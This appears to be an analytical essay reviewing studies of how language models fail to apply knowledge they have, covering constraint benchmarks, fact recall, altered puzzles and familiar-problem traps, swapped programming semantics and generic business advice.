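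The judge was shown the right answer each time but relied more on the description of the constraint. That description was false for those versions, so the people who wrote the instructions share the blame. The mistake is easy to make because using one description for both halves of a pair looks tidy, and checking only the constrained versions would not have revealed it. Writing separate instructions for each version avoids the mistake, as does reading the choice directly.

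In their follow-up paper, Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 with four different allowances for thinking before it answered, using Qwen3-32B as the only judge. They report Claude's accuracy without the constraint as 0.04, 0.01, 0.03 and −0.02. Accuracy cannot be negative, so at least one of these numbers is wrong, and the others are hard to trust as evidence that thinking makes a model over-apply constraints. It is unclear whether the judge caused the problem.

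### How far the scores can be trusted

DeepSeek V4 Pro's selectivity of 0.876 is slightly above the human raters' 0.867, but this does not mean the model does as well as people. The raters' majority defined the right answers, and a pair was kept only if at least four of five raters agreed on each version. That rule alone guarantees the raters a selectivity of at least 0.6. It also means that their majority was right on both versions of all 100 pairs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's most frequent answer was right on both versions of 88. A fair comparison needs new people who had no part in choosing the scenarios. The 22 raters and auditors were also a fixed group, and some saw revised versions of scenarios they had judged in an earlier round.

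The texts are a further weakness. Raters found the versions without the constraint less natural, scoring them 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 on average in the three rounds, compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for the versions with it. An edit of one or two words can leave a question that nobody would bother to ask. A model might respond to the oddness as if there were a hidden catch and choose the cautious option, which would count as over-application. Claude also helped draft the texts, which could have favoured Anthropic's models, although the two tested came only fourth and sixth.

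Forced choice makes the task easier in one respect, because the right action is always one of the options. In the benchmark of impossible requests by Wu and colleagues, a model has to raise the objection itself and then decline to work out a plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ranked first on CORE-100, did both on only 14.4% of those requests and raised no objection on 51.8%. GPT-5.4, which ranked second to last on CORE-100, did both on 41.2%. The tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but high selectivity between two printed options doesn't guarantee that a model will object when a plan cannot work. The impossible requests also lack feasible twins. Adding a request to carry water with a ladle, to match the one with the slotted spoon, would show whether a model that objects is responding to the holes.

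Scores also change with the pairs and the grading. The follow-up paper by Li and colleagues reports results from May 2026 on an earlier set of 100 scenarios, graded by the model judge. GPT-OSS-120B missed 31% of constraints and over-applied 13% in that test. On CORE-100 in July, it missed 13% and over-applied 24%, so its main fault changed from missing constraints to over-applying them. GPT-5.4's selectivity was 0.61 both times, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.49 to 0.82, overtaking it. Providers may have updated some models in between, but GPT-OSS-120B is unlikely to have changed because its weights are public. I would give the July figures much more weight because they rest on better-matched pairs and more reliable grading, though they cover only ten models in one month.

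Even a perfect score would not show how a model reached its answers. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because they can expose a model that gets the cases around a question wrong but cannot confirm that it would get all of them right. A model could pass the couch and lamp pair by considering weight and size, or by relying on associations from many training texts in which couches arrive by van and people carry lamps home. Further edits would help show which it had done. For example, a model that relied on those associations would give wrong answers for an inflatable couch, which is easy to carry, and a marble floor lamp, which is not.

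## Knowledge that a model has but does not use

The simplest way to check whether a model knows a fact is to ask it directly, as Wu, Xue and colleagues did with their impossible requests. But a model can answer a direct question incorrectly even when it has stored the fact.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the source passage up to the answer, then having it continue the text or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage, for this example two about the band and two about the club.

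GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. The scoring rules widen this gap, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but counted as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly. Still, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its stored facts when the questions asked about them in the same direction as the passage stated them.

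### Telling similar patents apart

In *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of a model's error on a task comes from missing knowledge and how much from unused knowledge. They showed models pairs of patents with very similar texts and asked whether the two describe the same invention. The right answer is always no, because US patent examiners granted the two separately.

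The patents in one pair both describe wireless devices that receive a broadcast and reply only if they fail to decode it. In one, the network signals to the device how many times it will repeat the broadcast; in the other, it signals to a group of devices which radio resources to use for their replies. All three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 to 405 billion parameters (adjustable weights), failed to tell these patents apart.

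The full collection covers about 1.3 million computing patents and 178,000 biomedical ones. The main experiments used 5,000 random pairs. Each model judged every pair three times, rating its confidence from 0 to 10 each time, and the answer with the higher total confidence counted as its answer. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly called about 70% of the pairs the same.

Wu, Bao and colleagues then had the model write up to six background questions about each patent. Some asked for basic definitions, and others asked how the parts work together or what the invention improves. The model judged the pairs again with the questions alone, with its own answers to them, or with answers it had drawn from retrieved scientific papers. If E is the error rate, the comparison gives

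unused knowledge = E(no questions) − E(own answers)

missing knowledge = E(own answers) − E(answers from papers)

The idea is that the model's own answers cannot contain knowledge it lacked, so any improvement from them must come from knowledge it had not been using. If answers from the papers help further, they presumably supply something the model lacked.

The model's own answers reduced errors more than then adding the papers did, and the questions alone helped a little. Wu, Bao and colleagues conclude that most errors come from knowledge the model has but does not use. However, they show the error rates only as curves and give no percentages for the errors removed by the answers and by the papers. Some errors also remain even with the papers, so the larger drop from the model's own answers does not prove that unused knowledge causes most errors.

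A more serious problem is that "different" is always the right answer. A model can therefore improve just by giving that answer more often, as with a benchmark that never includes the gift card. Each patent came with its own questions and answers, so the added text may have made the two patents look less alike. One of the study's checks supports this suspicion. Random passages from the same papers also reduced errors somewhat, and the proper answers were significantly better than the random passages only with four or more questions per patent.

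The researchers checked for some biases by asking both "Are they different?" and "Are they the same?" Mistral 7B tended to answer yes to both, and Qwen 2.5 7B tended to answer no to both. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on pairs made of a patent and a rewritten version of it, where "same" is correct, but they gave it worked examples instead of background questions. Asking the background questions about those pairs would show whether the questions help the model recognize real differences. Without that test, the study is good evidence that a model's own notes can change its judgement, but weak evidence about how much of the error comes from unused knowledge.

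Llama 3.1 8B also made fewer errors with questions written by itself or a 1-billion-parameter model than with those written by models with 70 or 405 billion parameters. The smallest model's questions were more basic, with 68% containing "what is" or "what are", compared with 44% of the largest model's. Perhaps the 8B model was mostly failing to bring up simple definitions, though it may also just have answered the harder questions badly.

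### Which river is longer?

Comparing two rivers is a cleaner test because we know exactly which knowledge the model should use. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare items on ten attributes, such as the length of rivers, the population of cities and the heat of peppers. Most attributes had about 1,000 items. The models answered each comparison in 12 versions, with six wordings and both orders of the names, which gave roughly 18,000 usable answers per model for rivers alone. The researchers also asked separately for the figures, such as the length of each river.

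The models' figures ranked the pairs correctly more often than their direct comparisons did. The smallest models compared pairs barely better than chance. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave figures that ranked items more accurately than the figures from much larger models, but they did worse than those models at direct comparison. They often chose one river as longer after giving figures that implied the opposite.

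The method somewhat favours the figures. The researchers used the most confident of three estimates, and if a reply contained several numbers, they took the one closest to the truth, but they counted each comparison on its own. This may inflate the gap, but it does not explain why the comparisons changed with the order of the names.

Order was one of three cues that Lehmann and colleagues examined. The others were how famous an item is, measured by page views, and how closely its name is associated with words such as "longest" rather than "shortest". Famous rivers do tend to be longer, so a model that relies on fame can look knowledgeable. The researchers therefore selected a balanced subset in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. They did the same for the ranking implied by the model's own figures. For each of these they calculated

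risk ratio = accuracy when it points to the right answer / accuracy when it points to the wrong one

A ratio of 1 means no effect. For order, the ratio compares the position the model favours with the other one.

| What points to the answer | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of the names | Almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, and the strongest cue for every model |
| Fame | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association with words such as "longest" | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
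| The model's own figures | Around 1.5 for the largest models |

For most of the small and medium-sized models, the order of the names mattered more than whether the models' own figures were right. A ratio of 2 means, for example, that a model is right 80% of the time when the longer river is in the position the model tends to pick, and 40% of the time when it isn't.

A simple statistical model, trained to predict each language model's choices from the three cues alone, had an average accuracy of between 59% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. It predicted the smallest models' choices better than those models' own figures did, but for larger models the figures were the better predictor.

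These percentages are easy to misread because the cues are often right outside the balanced subset. When Qwen3-32B compared atomic numbers, the cues predicted 75% of its choices. But the less famous of two elements has the higher atomic number in 76% of the pairs, so fame alone would predict a perfect model's choices about as well. The balanced subset is much better evidence that the cues influence the answers.

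Larger models had more knowledge, and they also followed their own figures mainly when those figures were a good guide. Lehmann and colleagues examined cases where a model's figures and the cues pointed to different answers. In the largest models, the gap between the two figures was on average about 0.8 standard deviations wider when the model followed its figures than when it followed the cues. In the smallest models, there was almost no difference. The larger models also tended to follow the cues when their figures were inaccurate or varied with the wording of the prompt. This can be sensible, since a river's fame may be a better guide than a wild guess at its length.

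Letting the three Qwen3 models write a chain of thought raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and their agreement with their own figures by about as much, though that agreement was still incomplete. In some chains of thought, the model seemed to choose first and then produce numbers to justify its choice. In others, it gave different numbers than before. Asked directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686. While reasoning about which was lower, it put them at about 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis. So a model can contradict its earlier figures and be right, and "what the model knows" may depend on how someone asks.

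### A puzzle, a toddler and two federal agents

Models also fail to use what they know in longer tasks, where the unused knowledge may be a method rather than a number. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Sotala describes several such cases from early 2025. Each was observed once, without controls, in a model that is now old.

One of Sotala's tasks was to find the smallest number of moves that would turn one arrangement of a sliding puzzle into another. The puzzle had six named pieces on a three-by-three grid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, proposed illegal moves and lost track of pieces. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 all moved a piece diagonally at some point. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution as the shortest, but the shortest takes 15 moves.

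When Sotala began by asking how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude named a suitable search algorithm. Given the same puzzle in the next message, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. Claude evidently had the method but had not applied it when given the puzzle alone. The general question may have helped by prompting Claude to use the algorithm, to write code, or both.

Readers soon retested the puzzle. OpenAI's o1 and o3 solved it by writing a search program, without needing a preliminary question, and o4-mini-high also gave a valid 15-move solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right algorithm but did not run it, and wrongly answered 23.

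In another case, Sotala asked Claude how a character aged two or three would think and behave, then had it write one, but the character's thoughts were too sophisticated. In a new chat, Claude judged that the child seemed between four and seven, depending on the scene, and it easily made the thoughts fit the age better when told to. Sotala suggests that few stories portray a toddler's inner life accurately, so Claude followed the usual way of writing children. This is fairly good evidence of unused knowledge, because Claude assessed the text in a separate chat, without Sotala first pointing out the mistake.

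The third case is weaker evidence. Sotala was planning a story about two federal agents with police powers who investigate a haunted hospital, and Claude suggested that they pose as health and safety inspectors. When Sotala objected that they could use their own authority, Claude immediately agreed and blamed "classic 'undercover' tropes". But models often agree with criticism whether or not it is right, as Sotala notes elsewhere in the post. The prompt also said that hostile spirits possessed or manipulated some of the staff, a decent reason for a disguise, and one reader pointed out that real agents sometimes pose as members of other agencies. The readers who retested the puzzle did not report retesting the toddler or agent cases.

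### What keeps the knowledge out

One explanation is that models favour outputs that are common in text. McCoy and colleagues made an early case for this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), and Lehmann and colleagues connect that paper with the pull of famous names. In one experiment, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher more reliably when the hidden message was a likely sentence than an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. A model that can apply the rule may therefore still produce a more familiar sentence instead of the correct one. The evidence comes from the model's answers, not from measurements of its internal workings, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

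What looks like one skill may also be a collection of narrow rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) examined the neurons of language models doing arithmetic and found that many of them each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, and make some answers more likely. Their combined effects produce the right answer without a general procedure for addition. Distance and the requirement seemed to combine in a similar way in the car wash sweeps, but the similarity is only suggestive because those sweeps did not look inside the models.

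A model may also need to write something before it can recall a fact it has stored. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, thinking first recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of those they had not stored. These simple facts needed no working out, so the benefit probably came mainly from better recall.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why writing helps, using two sets of 1,000 factual questions and models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other, although the repeated sentence contains no information about the question. Writing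 the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. Each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers, and the model can apparently use that computation even when the text is uninformative.

With its own chain of thought, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so on a single try the filler accounted for most of the improvement. The filler fell further behind the chain of thought when the model had up to 100 tries per question and needed only one right answer. Adding more filler stopped helping beyond a certain length.

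The content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts mentioned in each chain of thought, removed statements that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. These facts helped the model more than filler of similar length did. Without reasoning, the model misnamed the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly when given a list of the first nine. Related facts seem to make the right one easier to retrieve.

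The facts a model states in its chain of thought can also mislead it. On the harder set, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact the researchers checked was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the facts and the answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

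These experiments show that changing the text before an answer changes what a model recalls, but they do not show what happens inside the model. They also concern facts that are hard to retrieve, whereas any capable model can say that a car wash needs a car. Li, Krishnan and Padman found this requirement reflected in models' internal states, so the difficulty may come later, in how much the requirement affects the choice. Writing the requirement down could still give it more influence, which may be why asking a model to state the goal first sometimes works.

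Reasoning models do not always do this kind of writing well on their own. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that models recalled facts better on trivia questions when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics or programming. Rewarding correct answers during training also improved recall. Models trained mainly on calculations and code may have had less practice at searching their memory for a fact that the question does not mention.

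## Familiar problems with one fact or rule changed

The car wash question does not state the decisive fact. Models also go wrong when a question states the decisive fact plainly but otherwise closely resembles a problem common in their training data.

In a standard school problem, two cars set off at the same moment from cities 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 km/h and 70 km/h. The distance between them shrinks by 130 kilometres an hour, so they meet after 300/130, or about 2.3, hours. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed one phrase so that the cars drive away from each other, which means they never meet. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got this version wrong.

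The researchers wrote the puzzle in Chinese, and the Chinese wording clearly means that the cars are driving apart. Their English translation has the cars travelling "in the opposite directions", which is also true of two cars about to meet, so o1's failure on the translation is weaker evidence of poor reasoning.

In such puzzles, the familiar problem itself is the cue. Song and colleagues call the failure to hold back the default answer "poor inhibitory control," a term from psychology.

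### Early tests

In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested models on "counterfactual" tasks, which are familiar tasks with an underlying assumption changed. For example, 15 + 26 is 41 in ordinary arithmetic but 43 in base 8. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024) reports that models such as GPT-4 did much worse at arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases. When the researchers slightly altered the starting position in chess, the models did no better than guessing at telling legal moves from illegal ones.

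A year later, Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. They also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five kiwis, and the added clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Accuracy fell less when only the names and numbers changed. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2026) reports that GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handle these name and number changes well.

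Nezhurina and colleagues found much larger swings in accuracy with a problem they first released in May 2024 and named after Alice in Wonderland. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. GPT-4 was right almost every time with some values of N and M and almost never with others, though the problem is equally hard with all of them. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, while most other models averaged below 40%.

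Three control questions about the same family showed that the models had the necessary skills. One asked for the total number of girls, which is also M + 1, and models that almost always failed the original question did well on it. They could count Alice among the girls but did not do so when asked how many sisters her brother has.

Reasoning models did better on later versions of the problem, but unevenly. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70%, and their scores varied little. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 got 59%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output got 0.3% on the same version, although it scored 94% on a standard test of competition mathematics.

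Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the Alice problem, solved the original nearly every time but did badly on a similar version with both Alice and Bob that was not yet public. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original had got into its training data. They produced the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B by training it on examples of the original problem. This explanation is uncertain for Claude, because a month is a short time for a puzzle to get into a new model's training data.

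### Reasoning past a stated condition

The puzzle of the two cars comes from RoR-Bench, a set of 215 pairs of problems, 158 of them text-only. Seventeen people collected brain teasers and children's puzzles from the internet, then changed as few words as possible so that each needed a different kind of solution. Yan and colleagues gave each text problem to 23 models five times and had GPT-4o grade the answers.

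DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 86% on the originals to 23% on the altered versions, and o1's fell from 86% to 30%. The average fall was 52 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because the researchers looked for originals that leading models could already solve. The low scores on the altered versions are therefore better evidence than the size of the fall. Long reasoning made little difference to those scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 27% without extended thinking and 25% with it.

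The picture problems show one way that recognising a problem can reduce accuracy. Many used famous optical illusions. In one, a figure made of identical shaded diamonds seems to get darker from top to bottom, and the altered question asks about each diamond instead of the whole figure. GPT-4.5 fell from 91% on the original picture problems to 18% on the altered ones. Yan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often named the illusion in their answers, whereas Claude models usually did not, and their accuracy fell less.

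Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, looked more closely at whether long reasoning makes the problem worse. They altered 84 competition mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles based on ten well-known ones. One of the ten is Fibonacci's rabbit problem, in which each pair regularly produces another pair. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there is never more than one pair. A model answering without long reasoning got this right. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, read the phrase as "temporarily infertile", and calculated the usual growing population.

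To separate such cases from simple misreading, Jang and colleagues had a language model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response took account of the stated conditions. The table shows puzzle results for pairs of models that differ mainly in whether they reason at length.

| Model (without / with long reasoning) | Correct without | Correct with | Conditions noted without | Conditions noted with |
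|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 84% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 86% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 89% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54% | 51% | 80% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 30% | 38% | 73% | 98% |

With long reasoning, Qwen3-32B noted the conditions more often but solved far fewer puzzles. It identified the decisive fact but then reasoned to an answer that ignored it. Long reasoning did not hurt every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well with and without it, and QwQ-32B did better than the model it was built from. There were only ten underlying puzzles, so a few hard ones could account for much of the difference. The models without long reasoning were still told to think step by step, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning.

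The altered mathematics problems gave a similar result. In one, z is defined as a positive real number, but reasoning models treated it as a complex number of modulus 4. When Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its score on altered problems from the AIME, an American competition, rose from 30% to 51%. Its score on the original problems fell from 73% to 29% because they needed the long calculation. On the altered problems, further reasoning often led the model away from a correct start.

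Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In wrong answers, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution than to the altered one grew as the reasoning went on. This fits their account but adds little support for it, because a response that ends up solving the original problem will resemble the original solution.

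### A prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs exchanged

In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, two prisoners each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves three. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. When the same two players play the game repeatedly, a well-known strategy is to begin by cooperating and then copy the other player's last move.

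Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, swapped the consequences of "cooperate" and "defect". In the flipped game, two players who both "defect" serve one year each, and two who both "cooperate" serve three. A player who wants to start with the mutually beneficial move should now choose "defect". "Cooperate" is now the selfish move, so choosing it is not in itself a mistake. But a model that chooses "cooperate" in both games is responding to the word rather than the payoffs, unless it switched to the selfish move for no reason.

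Ong tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, with three wordings of the game. The first named the game, the second left out the name but kept "cooperate" and "defect", and the third called the choices X and Y. Each entry below shows how often the model chose "defect" (or Y) in the first round, over 20 runs of each game. The figure for the standard game comes before the figure for the flipped one.

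| Wording | GPT-4o, reasoning first | GPT-4o, answering directly | Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | Mistral-Nemo, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Name left out | 0% → 35% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 15% | 0% → 0% |
| X and Y | 5% → 100% | 25% → 70% | 11% → 75% | 0% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, neither model ever changed its choice. Both cited the copying strategy in their reasoning and opened by cooperating, as they would in the standard game. When the moves were called X and Y, both models usually switched. They could therefore use the flipped payoffs, at least well enough to choose a first move, and the familiar words had kept them from doing so. But the third wording also replaced years in prison with dollars lost, so the names of the moves may not account for the whole difference.

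Ong suggests that reasoning may make a model more likely to treat a changed game as the familiar one, because under the second wording GPT-4o switched in 7 of 20 runs with reasoning and 14 of 20 without it. In one of the responses with reasoning, it recognised the prisoner's dilemma without being told, then got part of the payoff table wrong in a way that matched the standard game. The evidence is weak because there were few runs and reasoning had the opposite effect under the third wording. Ong did not test any reasoning models.

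### When plus means minus

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent equivalent of the number-base tests. It gave models a program in a small version of the language C, along with a complete set of formal rules for running it, then asked for the final values of the program's variables.

Each rule describes one step. The usual rule for addition turns the expression v₁ + v₂ into the sum of the two values. The swapped rule turns the same expression into their difference, v₁ − v₂, so a program that sets x to 7 + 2 ends with x equal to 5. Thimmaiah and colleagues also swapped multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", and "and" with "or". In another version, they replaced the familiar symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which is very rare in training data, and defined those letters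 in the rules.

The models were first tested on whether they could read the notation. Given a rule, a model had to pick its description from five options, and given a description, it had to pick the rule. Most of the 11 models got nearly all of these questions right in every version. The table shows how some of the models did on 162 programs with a median length of 19 lines.

| Model | Usual rules | New symbols | Swapped symbols |
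|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 95% | 77% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, thinking step by step | 77% | 48% | 2% |

Swapping the meanings of familiar symbols lowered scores far more than introducing new symbols in most of these models. A model has to override the usual meaning of a swapped symbol, for example by reading "+" as "minus", but a new symbol has no usual meaning to override. Thinking step by step did not help with swapped symbols. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score under the usual rules from 25% to 77%, but under the swapped rules the score fell from 5% to 2%. Checking whether the wrong answers match what the usual rules would give would show directly whether the models had applied those rules instead.

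The scores depend on how the rules are written. When Thimmaiah and colleagues repeated the test in a second notation with fewer, larger steps, QwQ-32B's score with swapped symbols rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. A single score for how well a model follows unusual rules would therefore be misleading.

Current training methods can produce a model that follows the swapped rules on short programs, as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, does. It did worse on longer, automatically generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, getting 69% right under the usual rules, 47% with new symbols and 39% with swapped ones. GPT-5-mini got 55%, 23% and 17%. Here new symbols lowered scores nearly as much as swapped ones, so habit can't be the main reason for the drop. Length probably contributes, because the programs with new symbols take up about twice as many tokens.

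The hardest task was to write out every step and every rule applied. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but even on the short programs it produced a fully correct record only 32% of the time under the usual rules and 35% under either altered set. The task was difficult because of the length of the record rather than the changed rules.

A follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), asked open-source coding models whether a program would finish or stop at an error and, if it stopped, which rule it had broken. Their accuracy again dropped sharply when the supplied rules differed from the usual ones. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026.

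### Typing errors, harder variants and human mistakes

A model might reasonably treat an altered condition as a mistake. Someone who asks when two cars will meet presumably expects them to meet, and correcting obvious errors is normally helpful. Some models do this. One of the altered puzzles by Jang and colleagues includes an explicit statement that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A reasoning model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

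Both groups tested this explanation by telling the models that the problem contained no mistakes. In the test by Yan and colleagues, o1's score on altered text problems rose from 30% to 41% and DeepSeek-R1's from 23% to 26%, but the average gap between original and altered problems shrank only from 52 to 47 points. Jang and colleagues tried three such hints on Qwen3-32B, whose score on altered AIME problems rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%. Some of the errors therefore probably come from models correcting supposed mistakes in the problem, but most remain when models are told there are none. The hint can also make answers worse. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%, and Yan and colleagues found that models often became too literal, for instance by disputing what "fair" means when asked whether a game is fair.

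Correction is even less likely to explain the programming results. The prompt contained a full set of rules with systematic swaps, and the whole task was to run the program by those rules.

Altered problems with no solution are a special case, because a model may assume that every puzzle has one. None of the models got more than 15% of these right at first. When the prompt included an assurance that the problem was correct and one worked example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5's score rose from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 3% to 11%. GPT-4.5 could evidently recognise many unsolvable problems once it had a reason to consider that possibility.

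Another explanation is that the altered problems are harder. This may be true of some problems in RoR-Bench, which are mostly at elementary school level but each need a new kind of solution. It does not fit the puzzles that Jang and colleagues altered, because the changes made them much simpler. Qwen3-32B solved about two-thirds of these puzzles without long reasoning, so they were within its ability when it failed with long reasoning. In the programming study, programs with swapped symbols are no longer than the originals and test the same operations as programs with new symbols. Difficulty alone would not explain why swapping the meanings of familiar symbols causes more errors than using an unknown script.

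People misread altered questions too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

The controls for this comparison are weaker than for the other two. Yan and colleagues considered that models, like people, may not be prepared for trick questions, so they first showed each model five other altered problems with their solutions. Scores rose by about 10 points on average, and o1 reached 44%. A person who had just read five such problems would probably be suspicious of the sixth. But neither puzzle study includes scores from people in its main results, so it is unclear how many of the altered problems an unprepared person would get wrong.

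### Easy questions for the models of late 2026

The altered-puzzle results come from models of 2024 and 2025, so they may not hold for today's models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google published on 24 November, provides the best recent evidence on easy questions in general. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, some with pictures. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

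*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes 136 families of four questions, each made up of a starting question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. The five best of 18 models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and each solved every question at least once in four tries. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations, they averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

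Some of the drop from about 97% to 86% comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would manage this only 89% of the time. The lower figure alone does not show that the variations confused the models, but it is more useful to anyone who wants to automate a task and cannot check each answer.

Kelly and colleagues also filtered the starting questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The error rates are therefore probably higher than on a random sample of everyday questions of the same difficulty.

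Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols. Visual errors such as miscounting mugs are different from overlooking a stated condition. Two of the exam's categories are more like the altered puzzles. One has 8 families and requires models to manipulate symbols strictly by rule while ignoring their meaning. The other has 13 and requires them to follow instructions that go against their natural way of answering. Together they make up about 15% of the exam, so a model could score high overall and still be weak at these tasks.

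## Advice in business, medicine and research

Researchers can't mark most advice right or wrong as they can the answer to a puzzle. A company that asks whether to compete on price or quality may never find out which would have been better. Researchers can still use a paired test, in which they ask for advice twice and change one detail. They can change a fact that should settle the matter, such as how long the company's money will last, and see whether the advice changes. This only works if people agree that the fact is decisive. Researchers can also change something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, and see whether the advice stays the same. This works even when nobody knows which option is better.

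### Seven strategic choices

Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina published the best-known study of business advice in Harvard Business Review in March 2026. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on seven pairs of opposed strategies. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists the pairs, which include differentiation (offering something distinctive) against commodification (competing on low cost), long-term against short-term goals, and using AI to support workers ("augmentation") against using it to replace them.

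The models had to choose one side of each pair. The researchers varied the kind of company, such as a start-up or a conglomerate, and the prompt, which was sometimes an open question and sometimes a request for pros and cons. In *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, Rogelberg (2026) reports a total of 15,000 simulations.

The models favoured the same side of most pairs whatever the company or the wording. The researchers had expected the choices to vary if the models were responding to each company's circumstances. Almost all the models recommended differentiation, augmentation and long-term goals. They disagreed noticeably only on whether to explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths, with ChatGPT tending towards exploring and other models towards exploiting. The researchers call this kind of fashionable advice "trendslop".

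Detailed company descriptions modestly weakened the models' preference for these strategies, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen, so Levina's statement in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* that the models chose them "regardless of context" is slightly too strong. Similarly, in the car wash sweeps, the unstated requirement shifted the models' preference but usually not enough to change the answer.

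When the models did not have to choose, they often recommended both options, such as being distinctive and cheap at once. Strategy researchers consider such mixtures risky because they leave a company without clear priorities. Forcing a choice prevents this, but it also prevents the models from asking for more information, as a careful consultant might.

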